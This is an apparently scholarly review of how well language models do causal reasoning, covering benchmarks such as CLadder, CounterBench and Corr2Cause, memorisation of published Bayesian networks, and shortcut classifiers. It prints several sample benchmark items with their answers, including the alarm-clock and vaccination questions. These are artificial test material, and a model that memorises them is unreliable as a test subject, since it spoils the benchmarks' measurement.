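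GPT-3 scored an F1 of only 0.12 on the earthquake network. It rejected nearly all the links, and its graphs needed 4.6 corrections on average. The true graph has four arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have needed only four corrections. GPT-4 scored between 0.51 and 0.64 on the other five graphs. On the earthquake network, it replied that it had no information about John or Mary, and Zečević and colleagues did not score its answers.

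GPT-4 probably had that network in its training text. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) ran completion tests on six standard networks and report near-perfect completions from models such as GPT-4. Given a network's name and a list of its variables, GPT-4 supplied every arrow in the cancer and earthquake networks and in Asia, a small medical network about lung disease. Asking about one pair of variables at a time, without naming the network, may not prompt the model to recall the graph it memorised.

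A perfect score on arrows doesn't prove that the model memorised the network, since it could guess from general knowledge that smoking causes cancer. Listing a network's variables when given only its name is better evidence of memorisation. The model did this perfectly for Alarm, a hospital-monitoring network with 37 variables, but scored only 0.49 on Alarm's arrows when given the full list of variables.

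Models also differ in what they have memorised. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, reproduced the Asia network from memory almost perfectly, leaving out one variable. It returned an empty list for the Alarm network and no correct arrows for a network about property.

### Larger published networks

In *CausalBN-Bench*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models on published Bayesian networks of different sizes. The newest model was GPT-4 Turbo, so these scores are also out of date. The best models came close to standard discovery programs on networks of up to 15 variables. Above 50 variables, they often scored less than half as well.

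The models usually found most of the correct arrows but also added many false ones. They were better at recognising chains than common effects (the GPT models had average F1 scores of 0.49 for chains and 0.37 for common effects), although Zhou and colleagues describe the differences between structures as not significant.

Zhou and colleagues also varied what the prompt contained:

- Encyclopedia descriptions of the variables helped the GPT models but lowered the scores of most of the smaller open models.
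- A table of 500 observations helped the GPT models on small and medium networks, but not on large ones. The open models could not process it.
- Descriptions and observations together gave the best results, provided that the variable names meant something.

More descriptive labels made almost no difference on networks whose variables have code names such as "s2251", because the researchers could find no meaning to put in the labels. The models were therefore relying mainly on associations with familiar words, even when the prompt also contained data.

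### Graphs newer than the model

Srivastava and colleagues collected four graphs that experts had drawn for recent studies, all published after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. They compared the PC algorithm, which uses only data, with a method that asks a model for the whole graph in steps. As *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) describes it, the model first names the variables that have no causes, then lists the direct effects of each variable. For 11 variables, this takes about 12 questions, compared with 55 for asking about every pair.

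| Graph | Variables | Arrows | F1, PC algorithm | F1, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 19 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 138 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

On the Asia network the same method scores 0.93. Srivastava and colleagues take the difference as a sign that memorisation inflated the older results. That is plausible, but the new graphs are also harder. Five experts disagreed so much about the Alzheimer's graph that its makers kept any arrow that two of them supported. The bus study has no complete reference graph, only lists of required and forbidden arrows.

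Scores also depend heavily on the method of questioning. Kıcıman and colleagues had earlier reported an F1 of 0.73 for GPT-4 on an 11-variable COVID-19 graph from the same source, asking about one pair at a time. Srivastava and colleagues used a pairwise method on their version of the graph and got 0.30. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, which were trained after the four graphs came out. GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same as the earlier models, so merely having a graph somewhere online does not seem to help much.

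Another test gave a more favourable result. *IGDA* (2025) used a graph of the brain published in July 2024 and a version of Llama 3 that had finished training in 2023, so the model cannot have seen the graph. The model proposed links, received the results of experiments on some of them, and revised its other guesses. It did well compared with simpler strategies.

None of these tests requires a model to know anything discovered after its training. Even a new graph about lungs mostly combines facts that were already known. The results therefore show how well models assemble known causal links into a new graph, which takes more than recitation but doesn't require discovering new links.

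### Where the errors come from

Many false arrows describe a real but indirect influence. An arrow from rain to slippery pavement is wrong only if "wet pavement" is also on the list of variables. If a prompt names only two variables, the model has no way to determine whether the list includes an intermediate one. Darvariu and colleagues found that including the full list in the prompt consistently improved the answers of two Llama models, but did not clearly improve those of Mistral 7B.

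*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (August 2026) still found this problem when it tested 12 models with downloadable weights on six graphs. The false arrows were concentrated on indirect links and on true links pointing the wrong way, and the models often assigned these errors high confidence. The pattern also held on the five graphs that showed no sign of being familiar to the models. Offering "no relationship" as a third option did not reliably help, although it had helped in every setting that Darvariu and colleagues tried.

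The wording of the question can also change the graph. Long, Schuster and Piché (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?*, gave GPT-3 pairs of statements about four small medical graphs and checked whether it rated the true one as more likely. Starting the statements with "According to medical doctors" raised its accuracy on a graph about alcohol from 33% to 83%, but lowered it on a graph about diabetes from 67% to 33%. Attributing the statements to "Big Pharma" lowered accuracy on three of the four graphs. Each graph had at most about a dozen possible arrows, so one changed answer moves the score by eight points or more.

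Long and colleagues found these results encouraging because GPT-3 beat the 50% expected from random guessing on every graph, with at least one wording of the question. But a graph without loops can have arrows for at most half of the ordered pairs of variables, so always answering "no arrow" would also have scored at least 50%.

Zhou and colleagues found that GPT models gave correct answers 83% of the time when asked "Does A cause B?", but only 60% of the time when "influence" replaced "cause". "Influence" suggests indirect effects, so a model that interprets the word literally will add arrows that are not in the reference graph.

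The models that Darvariu and colleagues tested gave different probabilities to a claim such as "rain causes wet grass" depending on which variable the prompt mentioned first. Because of this inconsistency, the researchers asked in both orders and took the average.

Some variable names can mean more than one thing. When asked about ozone and radiation, GPT-3.5 answered that ozone affects radiation, which is true of the ozone layer. But the measurements came from ground level in a city, where sunlight helps form ozone. Once Kıcıman and colleagues explained this, GPT-3.5 reversed its answer. In the Asia network, the variable "Asia" means a recent trip to Asia, and most of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested did better when it was named "Visiting to Asia".

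Some of the reference answers are themselves doubtful. The nerve-pain graph has an arrow from a damaged nerve root in the lower back to obesity. GPT-3.5 chose the opposite direction, and Kıcıman and colleagues cite medical research that supports that direction. Another disputed pair is the share prices of HSBC and its subsidiary Hang Seng Bank, since either could plausibly affect the other. Zečević and colleagues point out that the compilers of the Tübingen collection do not guarantee its answers. One of its pairs is the week in which a cow's milk was measured and the protein content of that milk. A model that scores 96% on the collection has therefore agreed with some doubtful answers.

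### Combining recall with data

The names of two variables can suggest which one causes the other, and data can show whether they are related. Many researchers therefore use a language model's answers as a prior for a program that then examines the data.

Darvariu and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of variables was related in 1,000 records, then multiplied this strength by the model's probability for each causal direction. The strength is the same in both directions, so the direction of each arrow depended on the model's probabilities. The table shows how many arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to correct the resulting graphs.

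| Network | True arrows | Random choice | Data only | Llama 3 8B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| Child | 25 | 45.3 | 25.7 | 43.1 | 28.0 |
| Insurance | 52 | 92.1 | 68.5 | 79.6 | 56.0 |

The combination is best for Asia and for Insurance, a car insurance network that mostly requires common sense. In Child, which concerns heart and lung disease in newborns, the model's answers were little better than chance and made the data-based graph worse. The graphs are poor in absolute terms. Only the first row has a method that needs fewer corrections than an empty graph, which needs one for each true arrow.

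These graphs came from just picking the highest-scoring arrows. Darvariu and colleagues used the same scores to guide a search program. The scores helped most when the program had little time to search, and trusting them moderately usually worked best.

Srivastava and colleagues trusted the model more. Their version of the PC algorithm kept every link the model proposed, regardless of the data, and adopted the model's directions. F1 rose to 0.71 on the smaller COVID-19 graph, 0.66 on Alzheimer's disease and 0.67 on the bus delays, better than either the model or the PC algorithm alone. On the large COVID-19 graph it reached only 0.07, compared with 0.05 for the model alone. Where a study had no published data, the researchers had generated records from the experts' graph, so those records could not contradict the graph as real ones might.

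Trusting the model this much is risky when its answers are bad. *HOLOGRAPH* (2025) tested a combined method on the Sachs network, which describes signals between proteins in a cell. The model's graph had an F1 of only 0.35. With 1,000 records, a data-based program scored 0.87 by itself and 0.75 with the model's graph as a prior. The prior did more harm than with 100 records, because its influence stayed fixed while the data became more reliable. In Nafar and colleagues' method for probability tables, by contrast, real observations gradually outweigh the model's estimate.

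The Sachs network also illustrates that a model may fail to recall a network it has seen. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) reports its Sachs results separately because its tests suggested that the model had probably seen the network before.

Newer methods try to limit the damage from a language model's wrong suggestions. *KG-SoftMAP* (2026) gives each suggested arrow a limited weight, so that enough contrary data can remove it. *PRCD-MAP* (2026) estimates from the data how far to trust the prior. Using a model's answers as the prior improved its results on air-quality and medical data, where the variables had meaningful names. In a traffic dataset, the variables were identified only by number, which gave a model no basis for suggesting links. Priors calculated from the data instead led to almost no improvement.

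Such checks are still not routine. *CauTion* (2026) criticises existing methods for using a model's answers without first checking how reliable it is in the relevant field. Even a single method's results can vary widely from one graph to another. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) compares a model-assisted method called Causal Disco with the PC algorithm. Causal Disco scored 0.72 on the smaller COVID-19 graph, where the PC algorithm scored 0.31, but 0.34 on Insurance, where the PC algorithm scored 0.62.

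### How much recall is worth

Analysts rely on background knowledge too. An epidemiologist who draws an arrow from smoking to lung cancer has normally read about the link, and few would object that this is only recall. Long and colleagues note that experts sometimes forget important confounders, and that consulting several experts is slow and expensive. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a model that only recalls known links would still save time, because most scientific studies mix known variables with new ones.

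Models can also suggest variables that an analyst has missed. Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2024), in *Hypothesizing Missing Causal Variables with LLMs*, removed variables from known causal graphs and asked models, including GPT-4, what was missing. The models were good at naming a step between a cause and its effect, but worse at naming a missing cause or effect. A confounder is a cause, so models are less helpful for finding missing confounders, which may be what an analyst most wants help with.

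The harm from a wrong arrow depends on how the analyst uses the graph. In Version A, a false arrow from rain to the sprinkler is harmless because the analyst would adjust for rain unnecessarily but get the same answer. Leaving that arrow out of Version B is worse. The analyst would not adjust for rain and would estimate the sprinkler's effect on the grass as 0.667 instead of 0.758.

Reversed arrows can be worse still. Suppose a graph of Version A wrongly shows wet grass as a cause of both rain and the sprinkler. An analyst estimating the sprinkler's effect on rain would then adjust for wet grass. Among days with wet grass, rain is certain if the sprinkler was off and has a probability of 0.216 if it was on. After averaging over wet and dry days, the analyst would conclude that turning on the sprinkler lowers the chance of rain by about 32 percentage points. This error is obvious in a garden,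 but a similar one about proteins could easily go unnoticed. Reversed links were among the most common false arrows in the August 2026 test and were often stated with high confidence.

For a new disease or a newly measured protein, there may be no established links to recall, which is why Long and colleagues warn that training text lags behind medical research. A model can still reason from similar cases, as a doctor would, but the names alone cannot show whether the new case is an exception.

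## Generated problems with every number supplied

If a question states the causal graph and every probability it needs, a model gains little from knowing the subject. A program can write thousands of such questions and calculate the answers, as the hobby programmer with the random graphs set out to do in 2023. The best-known collection for language models, CLadder, appeared the same year. In *CLADDER*, Jin, Chen and colleagues describe the generator they built to test formal causal inference separately from causal knowledge. Its questions cover all three rungs of the ladder of causation.

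### How CLadder builds a question

The generator first picks a causal graph with three or four yes-or-no variables and selects a cause and an effect within it. Jin and colleagues collected ten such combinations from the literature, including a chain, a confounder and a common effect. The generator then picks one of ten types of question, such as whether an intervention would make the effect more likely, and fills in the probability tables.

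An inference engine, a program that applies Pearl's rules, reduces the question to a formula containing only ordinary probabilities and calculates the answer. The prompt supplies the probabilities in the formula. Every answer is yes or no, and the two are equally common.

Finally, the generator picks a story and uses templates to put everything into English. The prompt opens with an instruction to imagine a self-contained world without any unmentioned factors. This rules out causes outside the story, a possibility Dettki's prompts left open.

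The stories come in three versions. The ordinary ones are mostly textbook examples, so models have probably seen some of them. The anti-commonsense version replaces one of the original variables with an irrelevant one, so that, for example, the ability to swim affects exam scores. The nonsense version uses invented words such as "zory" and "qixy". A model that relies on causal knowledge should do worse on both altered versions.

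The main collection has 10,112 questions, of which 3,160 are about association, 3,160 about intervention and 3,792 about counterfactuals.

### The alarm clock

*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) prints a CLadder item about a husband, a wife and an alarm clock. Whether the husband sets the alarm affects whether the wife does, and both affect whether it rings. The graph is the same as in Version B of the sprinkler network, with the husband as rain, the wife as the sprinkler and the ringing alarm as wet grass.

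| Husband sets alarm | Wife sets alarm | How often she makes this choice | Chance that it rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 26% | 8% |
| no | yes | 74% | 54% |
| yes | no | 76% | 41% |
| yes | yes | 24% | 86% |

The question is whether the husband would "positively affect" the alarm clock, disregarding the effect through the wife. Statisticians call this the natural direct effect. It is the change in the chance of ringing if the husband set the alarm but the wife behaved as she does when he hasn't set it:

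0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.0858 + 0.2368 ≈ 0.32

The effect is positive, so the answer is yes.

The same table gives different results for other types of question. The total effect of the husband setting the alarm is only 0.518 − 0.420 ≈ 0.10. The indirect effect, through the wife alone, is 0.190 − 0.420 = −0.23, because she sets the alarm less often when he does. A model that confuses the direct effect with the indirect one will therefore answer no.

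Many other mistakes would not show up in a yes-or-no answer. The main example in *CLADDER* asks whether vaccination increases the likelihood of death in a population where half the people are vulnerable. Among the vulnerable, 4% of the vaccinated and 7% of the unvaccinated die. Among the rest, the rates are 1% and 5.8%. The correct effect is 0.5 × (0.04 − 0.07) + 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.058) = −0.039, so the answer is no. When Jin and colleagues reuse the example to illustrate a solution, they assign the four rates to the wrong groups and get an effect of −0.021, but the answer is still no.

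The example was meant to show Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when the data are split into subgroups. The prompt therefore includes overall death rates of 5% for vaccinated people and 4.5% for unvaccinated people. These figures are impossible, because the overall rate must lie between 1% and 4% for the vaccinated and between 5.8% and 7% for the unvaccinated. With consistent figures, simply comparing the two overall rates would have given the right answer.

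### Scores from 2023 to 2026

CLadder was hard for every model that Jin and colleagues tested. GPT-3.5 scored 52% and GPT-4 scored 62%, while guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 did about the same on ordinary stories (62.3%), anti-commonsense stories (60.5%) and stories with nonsense words (63.1%).

Jin and colleagues also wrote a prompt called CausalCoT, which takes the model through six steps before it answers:

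1. Extract the causal graph.
2. Choose the type of question from a list.
3. Write the question in symbols.
4. Collect the probabilities.
5. Derive the formula.
6. Calculate the result.

This raised GPT-4's score to 70.4%. Most of the gain came from questions about association, where accuracy rose from 63% to 83%. On counterfactuals it rose by only 1.5 points, to 62%. GPT-4 was good at extracting the graph. In 100 solutions the researchers checked by hand, its arithmetic was right 99% of the time, but its formula was right in only 53%. A wrong formula often still gives the right yes or no, which is how the final score could reach 70%.

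Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025) found in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* that CausalCoT lowered GPT-4o's score from 82.0% to 79.6%. Having GPT-4o write a program for a causal inference library raised the score to 90.8%. The program helped most with counterfactuals, where accuracy on ordinary stories rose from 70% to 92.5%.

Shrestha and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,000 questions with ordinary stories, then on new anti-commonsense and nonsense versions with the names changed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best, scoring 89.1% on the ordinary stories, 88.2% on the anti-commonsense versions and 86.9% on the nonsense versions. The small model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 64.9% on the ordinary stories to 53.8% on the nonsense versions, close to chance. In a sample of 100 of GPT-4o's mistakes, 42 came from misreading the question, 27 from using a wrong formula, 23 from answering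 by intuition and 8 from taking the wrong numbers from the text.

Vamosi (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, ran two open reasoning models on all 10,112 questions and let them debate. One model answered, the other looked for flaws, and if they disagreed they exchanged up to two more messages. Qwen3 improved from 84.2% to 89.4% accuracy, and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output improved from 78.0% to 87.5%. The models disagreed on about a quarter of the counterfactual questions but only 7% of those about association. Vamosi did not compare the debate with asking one model to check its own work, so part of the gain may come from a second attempt.

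The table puts these results beside GPT-5.5's scores from an audit by Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*.

| Study | Model | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4 | 10,112 | 62.0% |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4 with CausalCoT | 10,112 | 70.4% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 in three versions | 82.0% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 in three versions | 88.1% |
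| Vamosi | Qwen3 | 10,112 | 84.2% |
| Vamosi | Qwen3 after debate | 10,112 | 89.4% |
| Clarke and colleagues | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 9,866 new | 81.4% |
| Clarke and colleagues | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 9,866 new | 94.7% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the questions and prompts differ. One human expert got 82% of 50 questions right in 2023. Vamosi cites a later study in which three trained graduate students averaged 94.8% on 100 questions, about the same as GPT-5.5 with reasoning.

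Xu and colleagues obtained much lower scores by altering the questions. They translated 8,305 CLadder items into short programs, changed one probability in each and ran the program to get the new answer. The altered prompt keeps the original figure and adds an instruction to assume a different one. Accuracy fell by about 20%, and it fell less when the added sentences were irrelevant. Xu and colleagues see such drops as a sign that models rely partly on recall.

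However, the prompt allowed only "yes" or "no", so models without built-in reasoning had to take in the revision and do the calculation without writing out any steps. The alarm clock problem is also among the altered items. Changing its first figure from 8% to 25% lowers the direct effect from 0.32 to 0.28, but the answer is still yes, and no value of that figure could change it to no. A model that repeated the old answer would be right here, so it would help to know how often the models failed on items whose answer had changed.

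### Scoring well without the graph

Clarke and colleagues examined what can be concluded from a high CLadder score. They used the original generator to make 9,866 new questions, so that no model could have memorised them, and trained a random forest to answer them. A random forest is a standard classifier that combines the votes of many simple decision trees.

Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest on superficial features of each question, such as its length, the first, second and last probabilities, how these compared in size, and whether the text contained phrases like "increase" or "less likely". They gave it neither the graph nor the names of the variables. It scored 86.8% on questions it had not trained on, better than GPT-5.5 without reasoning. An earlier analysis by other researchers had rated CLadder among the tests least open to such shortcuts, but that analysis looked at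 linguistic features, whereas Clarke and colleagues also used the numbers.

In the generator's code, they found three reasons why the answers are predictable:

- **Fixed directions.** In the "easy" set, each ordinary or anti-commonsense story has causal effects that consistently point the same way, whatever the exact numbers. The "hard" set reverses these directions. Knowing the story and the set is often enough to know the answer.
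- **The common-effect graph.** If two causes share an effect and have no other connection, changing one never changes the other. The answer to a question about that change is the same for all probabilities.
- **Collider-bias questions.** These ask whether one cause affects another among cases selected for their common effect. The answer is always no, or always yes if the question asks whether it does *not* affect it. The prompt states a correlation, but the generator never uses it to work out the answer.

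The two patterns involving common effects are not really tricks. In one collider question, which Vamosi reprints, talent and hard work both help students get into elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among those admitted. The model is asked whether talent affects being hard-working. The correct answer is no, because the correlation comes from selection, as in Pearl's graduate-school example. A reader should be able to work this out from the graph alone. But the test has no contrasting items where the answer is yes, so it can't distinguish a model that has learned to say no from one that has understood the graph. Jin and colleagues acknowledged that the answer never varies. They also left out questions about the effect of an intervention on this graph because the answers would be trivial.

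Language models can also learn patterns in how the questions are generated. Clarke and colleagues chose four open models that had probably not been trained on CLadder. They scored between 52% and 64% on the new questions. After further training on 2,000 CLadder questions with answers, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion.

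This is a less obvious kind of contamination. A model is contaminated when its training data includes test questions or others from the same generator. Fresh questions stop a model from reciting stored answers, but they don't help if the model has learned how the generator works. Shrestha and colleagues tested their models for memorised CLadder questions and found none, but that kind of test would miss a learned pattern. CLadder has been public since 2023, and many copies are online. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, produced CLadder-style text without being asked to. They conclude that exposure to CLadder data is the most likely explanation for recent models' high scores.

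### Removing the graph and the numbers

If a model reasons from the graph, it should do worse without it. Clarke and colleagues deleted the sentences that state the graph, the opening sentences about the imaginary world, or both. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rest of the prompt often reveals the graph. Without its opening, the alarm-clock question still gives how often the wife sets the alarm when the husband does and when he doesn't, and how often it rings in all four cases. It also refers to a mediation effect "through wife". A reader can easily work out the missing arrows. The generator supplies the probabilities used in the correct formula, so the choice of numbers is also a clue to the graph.

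Clarke and colleagues then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance, although they had expected it to fall to 50% because nobody could calculate the answer any more.

But a yes-or-no question doesn't always need an exact calculation. With the 8% missing from the alarm-clock question, the direct effect could be anything from 0.08 to 0.34, so the answer is still yes. With the 54% missing, the answer is yes unless that figure is above about 97.6%. Even when a question depends on just two probabilities and one is missing, a guess can beat chance. If the remaining figure is 80%, for example, the missing one is probably lower. If all values are equally likely, guessing this way is right 75% of the time, so the models' scores of 61% to 71% are not surprising.

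With all the probabilities removed, a model has only the story and the wording to work from. It can still make some sensible guesses, such as that setting an alarm makes it more likely to ring. A model could therefore get scores much like these by calculating when it has the numbers and guessing from causal knowledge when it doesn't. A fairer test would let the model reply that the question cannot be answered.

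Another experiment gives more reason to doubt models that answer without reasoning. Clarke and colleagues took questions about whether an outcome is more likely than not overall, deleted one token at a time, and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. On one question, the model was always right until they removed "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question with other variables, it was right only 8% of the time before any deletions. Such changes would not affect someone doing the calculation. But GPT-5.2 got 99.1% of this type of question right with reasoning switched on and 74.9% without, so the instability probably affects mainly its immediate answers.

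### Whether exposure explains the scores

Results for each question type are a better test of the exposure explanation. OLMo 3.1 is the largest of the four open models that had probably not seen CLadder, and its scores here predate the extra training.

| Type of question | OLMo 3.1 | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall probability | 54.5 | 93.8 | 82.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
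| Correlation | 53.2 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| Explaining away | 70.1 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Collider bias | 50.0 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Effect of an intervention | 97.3 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| What to adjust for | 51.4 | 62.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Effect on those treated | 47.5 | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Direct effect | 70.7 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Indirect effect | 60.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
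| Deterministic counterfactual | 63.2 | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |

Clarke and colleagues' main example of a shortcut involves questions about the effect of an intervention. A model can answer nearly all of these by comparing the first two probabilities in the prompt and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". But models evidently didn't need CLadder to learn this comparison. OLMo scored 97.3% on these questions with little or no exposure to CLadder, and a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, before the CLadder paper came out, scored 98.5%.

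The comparison is also the correct method when nothing confounds the cause and the effect, as in Version A. In Version B, the comparison understates the sprinkler's effect but still gets the direction right, so a yes-or-no question would not reveal the error. Clarke and colleagues found that comparing the first two numbers works even on questions that supply seven, so CLadder rarely shows whether a model can adjust for a confounder.

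Collider bias should be the easiest type for a model that has learned the patterns in how the questions were generated, since the answer never depends on the numbers. The random forest got every one of these questions right. GPT-5.5 scored 56.9% without reasoning and 94.5% with it. Exposure to CLadder doesn't obviously explain that difference, because both scores come from the same model. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 much less, raising its score from 50.7% to 58.6%, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol fell slightly, from 73.1% to 69.7%. These two models have apparently not learned the simplest pattern in the data, although they also do badly on a question that the graph answers directly.

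The deterministic counterfactuals give stronger evidence of reasoning. These problems contain rules instead of probabilities, for instance that either of two events makes a room dark, and the model has to work out what would have happened without one of the events. The random forest did no better than chance on them, while the two models in the table scored about 94% with reasoning. So at least on this type, the models' success doesn't come from the random forest's shortcuts, though it could come from patterns that the features don't capture.

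GPT-5.5 with reasoning also scored about the same on every published version of CLadder: 94.2% on the easy set, 94.5% on the hard one, 94.1% on nonsense words and 95.2% on anti-commonsense stories. A model that associated each story with a fixed direction would fail on either the easy or the hard set, so GPT-5.5 must have used the numbers.

The reference answers to questions about the effect on those treated may need checking. With reasoning, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 88.3% and 88.6% on these questions. Perhaps the models make the same mistake, or interpret about one question in nine differently from the generator.

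Clarke and colleagues are right that a high CLadder score is not enough to show formal causal inference, since a classifier that isn't given the graph gets 86.8%. But their results don't establish that exposure is the most likely explanation for high scores, particularly in models that reason before answering. They recommend keeping future generators private, or at least comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the public data. Asking for the number as well as the yes or no would also help, because a model is unlikely to arrive at 0.32 for the alarm clock by comparing two figures.

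### The transfer to CounterBench

Finally, Clarke and colleagues argue that success on CLadder does not carry over to a similar test. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 generated counterfactual questions, each involving five to nine events with invented names. The answer is yes for half of them and no for the rest. A typical question describes a chain in which X causes V1, V1 causes V2 and so on up to Y, then asks whether Y would occur without X.

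Seven OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about chance level. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better with reasoning than without it. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%.

This result fits poorly with the idea that the OpenAI models had learned CLadder's patterns. The four open models also scored about 50% on CounterBench before any training on CLadder, but between 59% and 72% after training on 4,000 examples. Learning CLadder's patterns helps on CounterBench, so a commercial model that had learned them should have beaten chance too. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the commercial models rely on different features from the fine-tuned ones.

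The random forest's success is also strange, because it scored 48.6% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, the questions in that dataset most like CounterBench. It may have benefited from a coincidence in the wording. The templates that Chen and colleagues print use only "causes" and "together cause". With such rules, removing any event on the way to Y also removes Y, so the answer is no. The answer can be yes only if a rule contains "or" or "not", or if the removed event doesn't lead to Y. The random forest's features include the presence of "or".

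Chen and colleagues' results are strong evidence that recent models can do these problems. They compared a plain question, CausalCoT and their own prompt, CoIn. CoIn gives the model worked examples and instructions to write the rules with AND, OR and NOT, work out each event in turn and check the result.

| Model | Plain question | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6% | 49.1% | 58.9% |
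| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o mini gets most of its score on plain questions by giving the same reply to every question in four of the five categories, which guarantees 50%. *Better Think Thrice* (2026), a paper on checking models' counterfactual answers, cites CounterBench as evidence of "near-random performance" across language models, but that is true only of the plain questions.

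Some of the errors are real. In one question about whether Wrox would occur without Nuv, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, Plog causes Skrim, either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, and Zimb causes Wrox. The correct answer is yes, because Zimb occurs with or without Druk. One CausalCoT solution leaves out the "not" in the condition for Plog and wrongly concludes that there is no Plog without Druk.

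Other answers depend on what "causes" means. In CounterBench's answer key, "X causes V1" means that V1 occurs exactly when X does, but in everyday English V1 might have other causes. Suppose rain causes wet grass and the absence of wet grass causes dust. By CounterBench's convention, there would be dust without rain, but if a sprinkler could also wet the grass, there might not be. A model that answers "no" whenever an outcome isn't guaranteed will get many of the "yes" questions wrong and could score near 50%.

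The convention even leads to a contradiction in one of the solved examples in the CoIn prompt, where Pexu causes Kraz, and Hwax results from Pexu without Kraz. Under the "exactly when" reading, Hwax can never occur, yet in the question somebody has observed it.

People can learn the convention. Two doctoral students averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions after receiving practice examples and guidelines and discussing how to answer, whereas the models in Clarke and colleagues' test got a prompt that asked for a one-word answer.

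A different reading of "causes" probably doesn't fully explain the low score, though. CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals are similarly worded, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94% of those right, against 50.3% on CounterBench. The drop could also come from the way the experiment collected or scored the replies. Readers can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model guessed, gave the same reply every time or used another convention. The next step would be to read the replies, then repeat the test with the meaning of "causes" stated in the prompt.

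## Problems whose variable names mean nothing

CounterBench, the nonsense versions of CLadder, and Dettki's stories with random strings for names remove the familiar subject matter, but their prompts still state what causes what. A harder kind of problem gives the model only a list of correlations between variables named by letters, and the model has to work out the causes.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, the best-known test of this kind. Each item has a premise, which states which variables correlate and which are independent, and a hypothesis such as "A directly causes C". The model judges whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

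A model can fail on problems with meaningless names for four reasons. It may depend on familiar names. It may lose track of a long derivation. It may need to infer a hidden value before it can calculate anything. It may also give a definite answer when the premise leaves the answer open. Recent models can largely manage without familiar names. Some still fail on long derivations unless they write the graph down, and the evidence on hidden values and open answers is more mixed.

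### What three letters can show

One Corr2Cause premise describes a closed system of three variables in which A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The question is whether A directly causes C.

C must be a common effect of A and B (A → C ← B), like wet grass in Version A, because a chain or a common cause would make A and B correlate.

This argument assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no independence is a numerical accident. The words "closed system" in the premise exclude hidden common causes. Otherwise, one unlisted variable could affect both A and C, and another both B and C, and the same correlations would appear even if neither A nor B had any effect on C. Pearl calls the second assumption stability, and it is also known as faithfulness.

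Now change the premise so that all three pairs correlate, but A and C are independent given B. Three graphs fit:

- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C

These graphs form a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply exactly the same independences. "B directly causes C" is true in two of the three, but a hypothesis is valid in Corr2Cause only if it is true in every graph in the class, so the answer is no. None of the test's six types of hypothesis is valid for this premise. The answer is yes for only three of the 90 items with three variables, and all three concern the common-effect graph. Their hypotheses are that A directly causes C, that B directly causes C, and that A and B have a common effect.

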